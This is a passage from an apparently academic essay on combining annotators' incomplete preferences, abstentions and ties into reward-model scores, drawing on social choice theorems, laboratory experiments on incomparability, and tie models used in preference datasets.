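A single score can also fail when every pair is ranked by at least one person. Endriss and Grandi (2016) point out in *Graph Aggregation* that pooling everyone's preferences can break transitivity. If one person ranks only $x$ above $y$ and another ranks only $y$ above $z$, the pooled list doesn't rank $x$ above $z$. If a third person ranks $z$ above $x$, the list forms a cycle.

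Suppose a prompt asks for a wedding toast, and the three answers are a funny one (A), a tender one (B) and a short one (C). Each of three annotators feels able to judge only one pair:

| Annotator | A against B | B against C | C against A |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | prefers A | cannot compare | cannot compare |
| Second | cannot compare | prefers B | cannot compare |
| Third | cannot compare | cannot compare | prefers C |

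No annotator considers B at least as good as A, so a single score must be strictly higher for A than for B. For the same reason, it must be higher for B than for C and higher for C than for A, but no three numbers can meet all three conditions.

These annotators are not irrational. The first might give A a utility of 0.6, B 0.4, gibberish 0, and C anything from 0.3 to 0.7. The other two might have the same numbers with A, B and C rotated. It matters that the abstentions are not ties, because indifference is transitive but incomparability in general is not (Pini, Rossi and colleagues, *Aggregating Partially Ordered Preferences*). If the first annotator were indifferent between A and C and between C and B, they would also have to be indifferent between A and B, but they prefer A.

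An aggregator with a utility set can handle this case by adding up one function from each annotator with equal weights. For any two answers, some of the sums score the first higher and others score the second higher, so the aggregator abstains on all three pairs. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to the three labels gives all the answers the same score, which Pareto\* forbids.

In the wedding example, no annotator contradicts another. In the cycle that Dong and colleagues use, two thirds of the votes favour each answer over the next and one third oppose it, so any score contradicts some annotators on every pair. Such majority cycles seem to be common in large groups. Dong and colleagues cite a result that the chance of one approaches certainty exponentially fast as the pool of annotators grows. It is harder to say how often cycles without opposing votes occur, because datasets seldom record abstentions.

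### One score for every selection

To see which single scores survive when there is no cycle, it helps to draw the utility functions as points. Since the scale of each function is arbitrary, we can give the better outcome of the no-conflict pair a utility of 1 and the worse one 0. If every $u_i$ has this form, then a weighted sum of them, put on the same scale, is

$$\frac{\sum_i \alpha_i u_i}{\sum_i \alpha_i},$$

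which is an average. Pareto\* therefore requires a single score to be an average of the functions in each selection, though the weights may differ from one selection to the next. Geometrically, the score has to lie in the convex hull of every selection, meaning the smallest convex shape that contains all its points.

In the boiler case, A has value 1 and C has value 0, so each utility function is determined by its value for B. Ann's value is 0.6, Bob's is 2, and Carla's range from 0.6 to 2. One possible selection from thirty Anns and seventy Carlas uses 0.6 for every Carla. Any weighted average of the hundred values is then 0.6, so the reward model must give B a score of 0.6, which makes it Ann's utility function.

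Suppose the developers score B at 0.7 instead, to give the seventy a little influence. Compare B for certain with a lottery with a 65% chance of A and a 35% chance of C. The thirty Anns prefer the lottery, by 0.65 to 0.6, and the seventy Carlas cannot compare the two. The score therefore ranks B above the lottery, by 0.7 to 0.65, even though nobody considers B at least as good.

The problem gets worse if we add strong Pareto, the condition from McCarthy and colleagues that stopped the aggregator from using only Ann's function. In the boiler case, strong Pareto requires a score for B above 0.6, while Pareto\* requires exactly 0.6, so a supporter of weighted sums cannot satisfy both conditions with a single score.

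With a fourth answer, the points lie in a plane. Let D be a script for a phone call to the landlord, and write each function as a pair of numbers, first for B and then for D. One annotator is decisive and has a single function, (0.2, 0.8). Another is undecided and finds every point on the segment from (0.8, 0.6) to (0.6, 0.2) plausible. A selection consists of the decisive annotator's point and one point on the segment, and its convex hull is the line between them. The lines for different selections meet only at (0.2, 0.8), so that is the only single score that satisfies Pareto\*.

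A weight of just 10% for the undecided annotator is already too much. If the developers take the middle of the segment, (0.7, 0.4), and give it that weight, the score is (0.25, 0.76). The following two lotteries show the violation:

| | 25% B, 75% D | 64% A, 36% C |
|---|---|---|
| Decisive annotator | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Undecided annotator, at (0.8, 0.6) | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Undecided annotator, at (0.6, 0.2) | 0.30 | 0.64 |
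| Score with a 10% weight | 0.6325 | 0.64 |

Neither annotator holds the second lottery to be at least as good as the first, but the score ranks it higher.

This is a strange way to respect an abstention. The undecided annotator is sure that B is better than D, since that holds at every point of the segment, yet the score has to put D above B, by 0.8 to 0.2. If the annotator had settled on (0.7, 0.4), the score could have given them any weight. Even a segment a thousandth as long would take away all of the annotator's influence, unless it pointed straight at (0.2, 0.8).

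More generally, if some annotators are fully decisive, any weighted average of their functions passes the test, because their functions appear in every selection. So developers can always satisfy Pareto\* with a single score by ignoring everyone who has any doubts. In the boiler case, they would ignore the seventy, which is much like dropping the abstentions from the dataset.

Things can go better when nobody is fully decisive. Take three annotators at about (0.1, 0.1), (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), each of whom is unsure of both numbers by up to 0.1 in either direction. Every selection is now a triangle. The triangles differ, but all of them contain the point (0.37, 0.37), so that score satisfies Pareto\*. The weights that produce it depend on the selection:

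| Everyone's numbers for B and D | First annotator | Second annotator | Third annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 lower | 7.5% | 46.25% | 46.25% |
| As given | 32.5% | 33.75% | 33.75% |
| 0.1 higher | 57.5% | 21.25% | 21.25% |

The score exists, but it would be hard to tell the first annotator how much their opinion counted.

It exists because these three annotators differ from each other far more than each is unsure of their own view. Annotators who think alike are a harder case. If all three found both (0.5, 0.5) and (0.6, 0.6) plausible, one selection would contain only copies of the first point and another only copies of the second, and no score can equal both. The same problem arises whenever all the annotators find the same two functions plausible and those functions differ by more than a change of scale, whatever else the annotators think.

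### How many annotators a single score needs

The triangles leave room for a score because three points in a plane can surround a fourth. Two points never can, and this generalises. Suppose there are $m$ outcomes and $n$ annotators, all of them undecided, and $n \le m-2$. Then, apart from coincidences, there is a pair of lotteries that none of them can rank:

1. With the no-conflict pair fixed at 1 and 0, each utility function is a point in a space of $m-2$ dimensions. Every undecided annotator has at least two different points, and finds the whole segment between them plausible.
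2. Take the midpoint of each annotator's segment. In a space of $m-2$ dimensions, some hyperplane passes through any $m-2$ points, as a line passes through any two points in a plane. So one hyperplane passes through all the midpoints.
3. Assume that the segments are in general position, meaning that none of them lies inside the smallest flat (a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional version) that contains all the midpoints. Then we can choose the hyperplane so that it cuts through every segment, with one end on each side.
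4. The recipe from the proof of the theorem turns the hyperplane into two lotteries. Each annotator has one plausible function that favours the first lottery and another that favours the second, so nobody can rank them.

We can give the decisive annotator from the last example a slight doubt about the phone script, so that their segment runs from (0.2, 0.7) to (0.2, 0.9). The line through the two midpoints then gives two lotteries, one with about a 44% chance of B and a 56% chance of D, and the other with a 53% chance of A and a 47% chance of C. The first annotator values the B–D lottery at 0.48 to 0.59, and the second at 0.38 to 0.69. Both ranges include 0.53, the value of the A–C lottery, so neither annotator can choose between the two. The one score that had satisfied Pareto\* now fails too.

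Without the general-position condition, the two segments could lie on one line with a gap between them, and any score in the gap would be an average of every selection. But the slightest change to somebody's utilities would usually break this arrangement.

Kurata and Nakamura use a stronger condition for their result on unanimous abstention. The chosen functions, two per annotator, and the constant function must together be linearly independent, which requires at least $2n+1$ outcomes. For a hundred annotators, that is at least 201 outcomes, while the midpoint argument needs only 102.

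Either number is tiny for a language model. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows ten billion possible two-token answers, which is more than the number of people alive. If each annotator is undecided about something and general position holds, no realistic number of annotators is enough.

That conclusion assumes that people value each answer independently of the others, which is surely an exaggeration. Suppose instead that everyone's utility is a weighted sum of the same $k$ features, such as politeness and accuracy. Fixing the scale removes one dimension, so the utility functions lie in a space of $k-1$ dimensions, and the argument applies only to groups of at most $k-1$ annotators. The HH dataset's 115 or so annotators would be too few for a single score to satisfy Pareto\* if 116 features mattered, but could be enough if ten did and the annotators disagreed widely. Whether a single score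 can satisfy Pareto\* therefore depends on how varied people's values are compared with their doubts, which can't be determined by counting answers.

One could also apply Pareto\* only to single answers, on the grounds that lotteries like 44% B and 56% D are artificial. The boiler case is then easy, since any score with A above B and both above C will do, and in general the only obstacles are cycles and pairs that everyone leaves unranked. But this restriction also removes the justification for a weighted sum, because Harsanyi's argument depends on the same lotteries that make Pareto\* so hard to satisfy. The rival score from the earlier example, with 1 for A, 0.5 for B and 0 for C, passes the weaker test even though it cannot be written as a weighted sum of Ann's and Bob's functions without a negative weight.

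### The weaker conditions already give the sum

If a single score satisfies Pareto\*, it is a weighted sum of every selection of one function from each person, and therefore of at least one selection. Developers can reach the second conclusion from weaker premises. Danan and colleagues note that when the aggregator's preference is complete, Pareto alone is enough, even if no individual has complete preferences.

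Non-Reversal leads to the same place. It constrains only one of the aggregator's functions, but a single score has only one. (The proof of this direction also doesn't need the special utility sets that Kurata and Nakamura assume for the full result.)

The example with one decisive and one undecided annotator shows how much the conditions differ for single scores:

| Condition | Single scores it allows |
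|---|---|
| Pareto | The triangle with corners (0.2, 0.8), (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.2) |
| Non-Reversal | The same triangle without the last two corners |
| Pareto\* | Only the corner (0.2, 0.8) |

Every score in the triangle is a weighted sum. Pareto and Non-Reversal allow the developers to give the undecided annotator a substantial weight, but Pareto\* does not. So for a reward model with one score, the weighted sum comes from conditions about people who agree on a preference, not from respect for abstentions. Pareto\* then rules out most or all of these weighted sums.

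However, Pareto does not determine which of the undecided annotator's functions to use, so a developer who picks (0.8, 0.6) is making a choice that the annotator did not make.

### Voting rules that are allowed to abstain

Voting theorists faced a similar choice much earlier, starting from Kenneth Arrow's theorem. Arrow considered rules that turn voters' complete rankings of three or more options into one complete ranking. If such a rule respects unanimous preferences and ranks each pair only by how voters rank that pair, it has a dictator, a single voter whose strict preferences always prevail.

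Pini and colleagues prove that letting voters abstain isn't enough to escape Arrow's impossibility result. If the collective ranking has to be complete, a rule that meets Arrow's two conditions still has a dictator. If the ranking may contain gaps but all its top options, or all its bottom options, have to be tied, such a rule still has a weaker kind of dictator. Whenever this voter prefers $x$ to $y$, the collective ranking never puts $y$ above $x$.

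We can avoid a dictator by letting the collective ranking leave some pairs of options unranked too. The simplest such rule ranks two options only if every voter agrees on them. It meets both of Arrow's conditions without a dictator, but it gives every voter a veto. Weymark (1984), in *Arrow's theorem with social quasi-orderings*, showed that some drawback of this kind is unavoidable. Once the collective ranking may have gaps, some group of voters decides every pair on which its members agree, and any two members can leave a pair unranked by disagreeing about it. Dokow and Holzman (2010), in *Aggregation of binary evaluations with abstentions*, found the same for yes-or-no judgments on connected issues, where the conditions that produce a dictator without abstentions produce an oligarchy with them. Endriss and Grandi obtain both dictatorship and oligarchy within one framework, in which an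 oligarchy's result is whatever all its members accept.

These theorems don't apply directly to reward models. Bradley–Terry fitting breaks Arrow's second condition, since comparisons with a third answer affect the order of A and B. Weighted sums of utilities break it too, because they use how much people prefer one answer to another. That is why thirty Anns with a weight of 3 could outweigh seventy Carlas without giving anybody a veto. The theorems also concern rules that must work for many possible sets of votes, whereas the arguments about Pareto\* concern one group at a time. In both literatures, though, people's incomplete preferences are manageable if the combined result may also be incomplete, and very awkward if it must be complete.

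Voting rules for incomplete ballots also differ on how an abstention affects a pair. Pini and colleagues study a majority rule that ranks A above B only if the voters who prefer A outnumber everyone who prefers B or cannot compare them. In the boiler case, thirty annotators prefer A and seventy abstain, so the letters stay unranked. Terzopoulou and Endriss, in *Aggregating Incomplete Pairwise Preferences by Weight*, want a complete ranking and compare only the votes on each side. They require the majority to prevail on a pair if no ballot compares either option with anything else, a condition that keeps the pair out of any cycle. If the hundred annotators see only the two letters, A wins by thirty votes to none.

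Their rules select the ranking that agrees with the largest total weight of comparisons. For the wedding toasts, A–B–C, B–C–A and C–A–B tie. Each agrees with two annotators and overrules the third, so a developer who needs one ranking still has to choose which annotator to overrule.

Terzopoulou and Endriss also ask whether somebody who abstains on most pairs should count for more on the rest. The requirement about majorities implies that each comparison has the same weight, however many others the voter made. A different requirement is that people with compatible one-pair ballots gain nothing by all submitting the combined list. It implies that each voter divides one unit of weight equally among their comparisons, so an annotator who judged a single pair would count twenty times as much on it as one who judged twenty. The Bradley–Terry loss weights every label equally, so by default it follows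 the rule implied by the majority requirement.

### A deployed model has to answer anyway

A natural objection is that the tenant still needs a letter, so the reward model might as well rank A and B.

Some philosophers would go further and deny that anyone, including the aggregator, should leave options unranked. One argument uses a principle that *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) calls Negative Dominance: one lottery can be better than another only if some possible outcome of the first is better than some possible outcome of the second. Carla violates this principle if we add a bland letter, E, that scores 0.7 on both Ann's function and Bob's. She cannot compare E with A or with B. But a coin toss between A and B is worth 0.8 on Ann's function and 0.75 on Bob's, so she prefers the toss to E, even though she doesn't think either A or B is better than E.

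In *Share the Sugar*, Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024) use such cases to argue against incomparability in general. They show that, given plausible background assumptions, anyone who accepts incomparability must reject either a weak form of Negative Dominance or a weak form of Pareto for lotteries. A single score avoids this choice because complete expected-utility preferences always satisfy Negative Dominance. The argument has some force against utility sets, and it should trouble supporters of Pareto\* in particular. They don't want the aggregator to hold a view that no person holds, yet their model allows it to prefer a lottery when none of the lottery's outcomes supports that preference. Still, Carla's preference for the toss is easier to defend than it sounds, because she doesn't know whether Ann's view or Bob's is right, and the toss does better than E on both.

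The practical version of the reply assumes only that people have to choose between options they cannot compare, not that incomparability is irrational. *Randomization vs. Selection* shows that systematically making such choices at random can lead to a chain of decisions that loses money. Suppose Carla has letter B and can swap it for A, and then swap A for the worse version of B, the one with a 10% chance of turning into C. She cannot compare the options in either swap, so she tosses a coin each time. A quarter of the time, she ends up with the worse version of B. She can avoid such losses by deliberately selecting one of the options instead.

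This supports using one utility function to decide what a system sends, because a function selected once and used throughout would never lead Carla from B to the worse version. It doesn't support the claim that the group prefers the selected answer. It also doesn't justify making annotators choose, a practice that Benavoli and colleagues attribute to a long tradition in statistics and machine learning. Annotators don't have to pretend they could rank the letters just because the system has to answer the tenant. Once the developers select a function to act on, they have given up on Pareto\* for that function and are relying on Pareto or Non-Reversal.

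They could try to keep part of Pareto\* by applying it only to pairs on which at least one annotator has a strict preference. A single score could then rank pairs on which everybody abstains, so the hundred Carlas and the lotteries through the midpoints would no longer be a problem. But the wedding toasts would still form a cycle, because somebody has a preference about every pair. In the boiler case, the score for B would still have to be exactly 0.6, because the thirty Anns prefer the 65–35 lottery to the option that a score of 0.7 would favour, and none of the seventy disagrees.

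## What it means when an annotator gives no preference

So far, the seventy abstentions in the boiler case have meant that those annotators do not consider letter B at least as good as letter A. Pareto\* depends on that reading, because it counts their missing preferences as agreement with the thirty who prefer A. In *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, Kurata and Nakamura write that "society should not ignore their silence". But annotators leave pairs unranked for several reasons, and Pareto\* is appropriate for only some of them.

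### Five reasons for a missing preference

Pareto\* forbids the aggregator to hold B at least as good as A if no annotator holds this. Whether an abstaining annotator meets that premise depends on the reason for the abstention:

| Reason | Does the annotator hold B at least as good as A? | Premise of Pareto\* |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference | Yes | Fails |
| Incomparability | No | Holds |
| Lack of knowledge | No, but learning more could change this | Holds for now |
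| Inattention | Perhaps | Unknown |
| Never saw the pair | Perhaps | Unknown |

An indifferent annotator thinks each letter is at least as good as the other, so one is enough to stop Pareto\* from applying. Suppose thirty annotators prefer A, sixty-nine cannot compare the letters and one is indifferent. Pareto doesn't apply because of the sixty-nine, and Pareto\* doesn't apply because of the one. Neither condition prevents the aggregator from ranking B above A, although nobody prefers B. If all seventy who don't prefer A were indifferent, Pareto would require the aggregator to rank A at least as good as B.

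Kurata and Nakamura have incomparability in mind, since their model describes people who are unsure of their own tastes. But an annotator who lacks knowledge may give the same answer on the form. They may not know whether the law gives the landlord a deadline for repairs, and might prefer B as soon as they found out. The premise is true of what they think now, but agreement that rests on missing facts can be misleading, as a later section explains. Drago and colleagues also separate abstentions that come from incomplete data or an ambiguous request from those that come from a real conflict between objectives, and their four-label model covers only the conflicts.

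If an annotator gives no preference because they weren't paying attention or never saw the pair, the missing preference is no evidence about the premise. A bored annotator might have preferred B after reading both letters properly.

### The small-improvement test

The usual way to tell indifference from incomparability is to make one option slightly worse and ask again. Developers could replace letter B with B′, a copy that misspells the landlord's name. Someone who was indifferent should now choose A, while Carla still cannot choose. She would start to prefer A only once the flaws had halved B's value, so repeating the test with bigger flaws measures how undecided she is.

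But an annotator who still can't choose may be unable to notice the difference between the two options, as the statisticians Rao and Kupper suggested in 1967. Such an annotator might see no difference between A and B, and none between A and B′, even if they can just notice the difference between B and B′.

We can rule out a fixed threshold of this kind by adding A′, a copy of letter A with the same mistake. Carla prefers A to A′ and B to B′, but she cannot rank either firm letter against either conciliatory one. Writing $r$ for a letter's score, we always have

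$$(r_A-r_{A'}) + (r_B-r_{B'}) = (r_A-r_{B'}) + (r_B-r_{A'}).$$

If Carla's answers came from a threshold, both gaps on the left would exceed it and neither gap on the right would, so the two sides could not be equal. A defender of thresholds can reply that the threshold may vary from pair to pair, because a misspelt name is easier to notice when the letters are otherwise identical. The four-letter test is therefore good evidence of incomparability, but not proof.

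### Incomplete preferences in the laboratory

Cettolin and Riedl (2015), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty*, ran an experiment that works like a small-improvement test. Students in Maastricht saw 21 rows, each with one urn whose share of winning balls was known and one whose share was unknown. They could bet on either urn or choose "I am indifferent", which left the decision to a fair random device. A win paid €15. The known urn's chance of winning changed by five percentage points from one row to the next, so a student with complete preferences should have been indifferent in at most one row.

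Of the 35 students in the main analysis, 48% chose the indifference option at least twice, and 83% of these did so in neighbouring rows. Cettolin and Riedl then replaced the unknown urn with a sure payment of €7.50, and 90% of participants used the option at most once. The steps between rows were the same size, so a failure to notice small differences poorly explains the repeated indifference with the unknown urn.

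The published version, *Revealed preferences under uncertainty* (Cettolin and Riedl, 2019), is more cautious. It added a task to separate incomplete preferences from a liking for random choice. About half of the participants who had shown the pattern behaved as if their preferences were incomplete, about a third seemed to like randomising, and the rest fitted both explanations. So roughly a quarter of all participants showed clear signs of incompleteness. Their doubts were also about a probability rather than their tastes, since every student presumably wanted the €15.

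For annotation, the wording of the option matters as much as the percentages. Cettolin and Riedl interpret many of these students as having said they were indifferent when they could not compare the urns. Tie labels in a preference dataset may likewise include cases where the annotator could not compare the responses.

In *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, Nielsen and Rigotti (2022) let people report indifference separately from not knowing their preference. They asked 639 people to make 50 comparisons between gambles whose payoffs depended on whether a dictionary's word of the day would be a verb. Each time, people could rank one gamble higher, rank both exactly the same, or say they didn't know how they ranked them. An algorithm used the answers to estimate each person's preferences and then chose between two new gambles on their behalf. It ignored every "don't know", which gave people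 a reason to be honest about their doubts.

About 39% of participants said "don't know" at least once, but they did so rarely. The answer made up 2.1% of comparisons with one reference gamble and 3.3% with the other, while "exactly the same" made up 4.5% with each. Participants seem to have understood the difference between the two answers. When both gambles were identical, 93% ranked them the same and fewer than 1% said they didn't know. They also tended to say "the same" about similar gambles and "don't know" about very different ones. A "don't know" took 10.5 seconds on average, compared with 8.8 for a clear preference. This gap is only marginally significant, but one would expect bored participants to say "don't know" faster.

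Most of the doubt appeared to be about tastes, which utility sets describe. When Nielsen and Rigotti told new participants the exact probabilities, 37% still said "don't know" at least once.

They also tested what happens when people lack information. Another 200 participants compared gambles in which some of the amounts were hidden:

| Gambles | Clear preference | The same | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
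| \$14 or \$x, against \$14 or \$x | 5% | 93% | 3% |
| \$14 or \$x, against \$8 or \$x | 94% | 4% | 3% |
| \$14 or \$x, against \$14 or \$y | 13% | 51% | 36% |

In the last row, nobody could know which gamble was better. About half the participants said the gambles were the same, and about a third said they didn't know. This is a problem for applying Pareto\* to such labels, because the same ignorance led to both answers and, of the two, only "don't know" satisfies its premise.

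Nielsen and Rigotti argue that people's preferences are much more incomplete than these answers suggest. Each person also made the same 50 comparisons with only two answers available, and 14% of clear preferences reversed between the two versions. Counting every reversal as hidden incompleteness would mean that about 95% of people have some, which is an overestimate because ordinary mistakes also cause reversals. But people reversed their choices most often on the questions where others said "don't know", so mistakes probably don't explain all the reversals.

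Other experiments also find evidence of incomplete preferences, but they don't establish how common these are. *Choice, deferral, and consistency* (2022), the experiment by Costa-Gomes and colleagues discussed earlier, found that transitive but incomplete preferences explained most deferring participants' choices better than ordinary rational choice did. In *Difficult Decisions* (2025), Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill report choices under uncertainty that even flexible models of complete preferences often cannot explain. They trace deliberate randomisation to indifference, hedging and incomplete preferences. According to *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018), Danan and Ziegelmeyer proposed a different sign of incomparability in 2006: a person will pay a small price to postpone the decision. Cettolin and Riedl object that this test assumes a link between being unable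 to compare options and wanting to keep them open.

True indifference is common too. Gerasimou (2021), in *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences*, let 138 people choose several items at once from menus of consumer goods. Most came close to maximising a utility function, and that function typically had more than three ties between different goods.

Even a low rate of indifference matters in a large group. Suppose each annotator has a 4.5% chance of being indifferent between two replies, as in Nielsen and Rigotti's main experiment, and that these chances are independent. Then the chance that none of a hundred annotators is indifferent is only about 1%, so Pareto\* would almost never apply to a pair, even if nobody preferred the other reply. The experiment used gambles rather than AI replies, and the rate surely varies between pairs, but a condition that one indifferent person can block can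 easily fail to apply in a group of this size.

### What developers do with these labels

Reward learning researchers have long tended to discard "no preference" labels. Drago and colleagues trace this practice to work such as Christiano and colleagues' 2017 paper on learning from human preferences, which left out the pairs that people couldn't compare. Drago and colleagues object that this treats a conflict between objectives as a failure of the annotator.

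Later pipelines often filter out close pairs before training. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, quote Meta's report on Llama 3, whose developers discarded pairs with similar responses. Qwen2's developers sampled several responses and kept only those a reward model ranked highest and lowest, so close pairs seldom reached the training data.

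The share of ties depends heavily on who labels the data and how. Human annotators gave ties in about 26% of the labels in the filtered version of MultiPref mentioned earlier. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, found so few human datasets with ties that they asked two language models to label Anthropic's HH dataset instead. Of its more than 160,000 pairs, Llama 3 called 847 equally good (about 0.5%) and Qwen2 called 3,553 equally good (about 2.2%). The models could answer only "Yes" or "No" when asked whether the responses were equally good, so the figures have no separate category for "cannot compare". Forms for human annotators often combine "equally good" and "cannot compare" too.

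Liu and colleagues also point to pairs in HH with almost equal scores, averaged over ten reward models from earlier work by Wang and colleagues. In one pair, a user wants a running routine and both replies ask what kind of running or programme the user has in mind, so a tie seems right. In another, a user asks about the themes of *Oliver Twist*. One reply lists several interpretations, while the other discusses homelessness and poverty at some length. The average gap rounds to 0.0, but the replies have different strengths, and a reader could easily find them hard to compare. We can't tell from a small score gap whether two replies are tied or hard to compare.

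Developers could learn more from the same annotators, with little extra work, by offering separate buttons for "equally good", "cannot compare" and "I don't know enough", and by occasionally showing the same reply as both options. An attentive annotator should call identical replies equal, so other answers would reveal carelessness or confusion about the buttons. Carelessness is not rare even in laboratories. Cettolin and Riedl excluded 20 of their 55 students from the main analysis for choices such as preferring the unknown urn to a certain win.

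### How models of ties work

Instead of discarding ties, developers can extend the Bradley–Terry model to predict them. The two best-known extensions both start from A's lead over B in score, $d$. Rao and Kupper's model requires a lead to overcome a threshold $\alpha$:

$$P(A)=\sigma(d-\alpha),\qquad P(B)=\sigma(-d-\alpha),\qquad P(\text{tie})=1-P(A)-P(B).$$

Davidson's model, from 1970, divides the probability between the three labels in proportion to

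$$e^{d/2}\ \text{for } A,\qquad e^{-d/2}\ \text{for } B,\qquad 2\nu\ \text{for a tie}.$$

Davidson's formula keeps the ratio of A labels to B labels at $e^d$, as in Bradley–Terry, while Rao and Kupper's does not. If $\alpha$ or $\nu$ is zero, ties disappear and both models reduce to Bradley–Terry. Chen and colleagues set $\alpha=\log 3$ and $\nu=1$, which makes equally good answers tie half the time:

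| A's lead | Rao–Kupper: A, tie, B | Davidson: A, tie, B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25%, 50%, 25% | 25%, 50%, 25% |
| 1.5 | 60%, 33%, 7% | 46%, 44%, 10% |
| 3 | 87%, 11%, 2% | 67%, 30%, 3% |

If we record the seventy abstentions in the boiler case as ties, the best fit gives A a lead of 0.69 in Rao and Kupper's model and 1.24 in Davidson's. Both models predict that more than a tenth of the annotators will choose B, though none did.

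The 2024 papers found benefits when the tied answers were nearly equal. Chen and colleagues built the two tie models into direct preference optimisation. In a translation test, they sampled 32 outputs for each sentence and scored them automatically. They treated the pair with the largest difference in score as a clear preference and the pair with the smallest difference as a tie. Adding the ties to ordinary training made the translations worse, but with either tie model the translations stayed about as good and the trained model stayed closer to its starting point.

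Training without ties also led to false confidence. On new tied pairs, ordinary training on clear preferences produced score gaps with a standard deviation of 13.2, so it often predicted a near-certain winner between almost identical translations. The Rao–Kupper version, trained on both kinds of pair, reduced this to 1.3. Its classifier correctly identified 72% of new ties, up from 33%, but its accuracy on clear preferences fell from 87% to 75%.

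Liu and colleagues calculated what happens if annotators who see a tie have to pick a winner, assuming they are equally likely to pick either reply. If the true lead is 1 and $\alpha=\log 3$, the Bradley–Terry fit gives a lead of only 0.77. Correcting for this shrinkage, with a larger threshold of $\log 5$, raised a small model's accuracy on held-out HH preferences from 53% to 60%. The even split is a reasonable assumption for indifferent annotators but not for undecided ones. In the earlier example, Carla picked the firm letter only 31% of the time when forced to choose.

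### Why a tie model misreads incomparability

In both models, a tie is most likely when the scores are equal and becomes less likely as they move apart, so every tie label moves the two fitted scores closer together. If a hundred annotators like Carla abstain on A and B and the developers record ties, the best fit gives the two letters the same score.

Equal scores imply that the assistant may send either letter, which is harmless, but they also imply that any small improvement to one letter should decide between them. If the firm letter had slightly neater formatting, it would score higher than the conciliatory one, even though the Carlas would still be unable to choose.

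The four letters from the small-improvement test show that a tie model cannot represent the views of annotators like Carla. Suppose a hundred such annotators judge all six pairs and the developers record each abstention as a tie. By symmetry, Davidson's model with $\nu=1$ gives A and B the same score, and gives their misspelt copies, A′ and B′, a score about 2.2 lower. It therefore predicts that 56% of annotators will prefer A to A′, and that the same share will prefer A to B′. In the data, everyone prefers A to A′ and nobody prefers A to B′. The two predictions are identical whatever the value of $\nu$, because A′ and B′ always get the same score. A model with a separate "cannot compare" label and more than one score per answer, like that of Drago and colleagues, can at least distinguish these pairs.

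### Pairs that annotators never saw

Most missing preferences in a large dataset are missing because the annotator never saw the pair, not because they abstained. HH has more than 160,000 pairs and about 115 annotators. If one annotator judged each pair, the average annotator judged about 1,400 pairs and never saw the other 99%. Even MultiPref, which has unusually many annotations per pair, has only four.

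If we read every missing label as incomparability, a single label becomes decisive, as it did in the example with twenty-one annotators. An accidental click would then count as much as unanimous agreement.

Danan and colleagues' second reason for using utility sets suggests a defence. A set can describe what an observer doesn't know about a person's complete preferences, and the developers know very little about somebody who never saw the pair. On this reading, an aggregator that follows Pareto\* may not rank B as high as A until the data establish that at least one person does. This caution is sensible if the aggregator may abstain, but much less so for a single score, which has to put A strictly ahead after one label. Pareto\* also rules out indirect evidence from comparisons with a third answer, however large the majorities, because the developers can't name anyone who prefers B to A.

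Developers could instead keep the original meaning of the condition and use the sample to estimate whether its premise is true of the whole population. This takes far more labels than they usually collect. If half the population considers B at least as good as A, there is still a one-in-sixteen chance that none of four randomly chosen annotators will. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of people hold that view, developers would need 299 annotators on that one pair, none of whom held it. Majority preferences are much easier to estimate, because one unusual annotator hardly affects them.

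### Whether selective annotators are more accurate

If people who abstain often are more reliable when they do judge, developers might want to give their labels extra weight. Terzopoulou and Endriss, in *Optimal Truth-Tracking Rules for the Aggregation of Incomplete Judgments*, work out how much. In their model, people answer one or two yes-or-no questions, each of which has a correct answer. Someone who answers only one question is right with probability $q$, and someone who answers both is right on each with a lower probability $p$. The rule most likely to find the truth is a weighted majority on each question, with weights

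$$\log\frac{q}{1-q}\ \text{for one answer},\qquad \log\frac{p}{1-p}\ \text{for two}.$$

Their example is a hiring committee that has one day to assess two papers. One professor spends the day on the first paper and calls it excellent. Two colleagues each read both papers and say the first is not excellent. Suppose the professor is right with probability $q$ = 0.8 and each colleague with probability $p$ = 0.7. The professor's vote then has a weight of 1.39 and each colleague's has 0.85, so the colleagues' combined weight of 1.69 decides the outcome. If $q$ is 0.9 instead, the professor's weight rises to 2.20 and exceeds the colleagues' combined weight.

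This model assumes that people who answer fewer questions are more accurate. Terzopoulou and Endriss justify the assumption by time pressure and multitasking, which may well apply to annotators with a quota. But someone might also answer few questions because they are careless or know little about the topic, and then giving their answers extra weight would make the result worse. The experiment by Costa-Gomes and colleagues supports the assumption only indirectly, because it measured consistency rather than accuracy. The advantage of people who could defer also seems to have narrowed as the experiment went on. Developers could measure accuracy directly by including questions with known answers. This would work for factual errors in a reply, but not for whether a tenant should sound firm or friendly, which has no known correct answer.

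Weighting also changes the reasons to abstain. Terzopoulou and Endriss show that people who want the group to find the truth have no reason to hide their judgments, but people who want the group to agree with them sometimes do, if they may choose which questions to answer. A person with views on two questions can withhold one view and gain weight on the other question. Such an abstention looks like any other in the data, but it could hide a firm preference for B, and Pareto\* would count it as agreement that B is not as good as A.

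## Whether comparisons of single answers can fix utilities and weights

Ann's utility of 0.6 for the conciliatory letter came from comparing it with a lottery over the other two answers. The theorem of Kurata and Nakamura, like Harsanyi's, is about preferences over lotteries, but annotators are asked only which of two single answers is better.

### One ranking, many utilities

If Ann answers consistently, her comparisons of the three answers to the tenant show only that she ranks A above B above C. With A fixed at 1 and C at 0, any utility for B between 0 and 1 fits that ranking. The table shows two possible values for B and, for each, the sum of Ann's and Bob's utilities.

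| Answer | Ann, if B is worth 0.6 | Ann, if B is worth 0.2 | Bob | Sum in the first case | Sum in the second case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, firm letter | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| B, conciliatory letter | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| C, "search the web" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With equal weights, B wins if Ann values it at 0.6 and A wins if she values it at 0.2. More comparisons of single answers would not distinguish these two cases, but one question about a lottery would. If Ann could choose between B for certain and a lottery with equal chances of A and C, she would take B if she values it at 0.6 and the lottery if she values B at 0.2.

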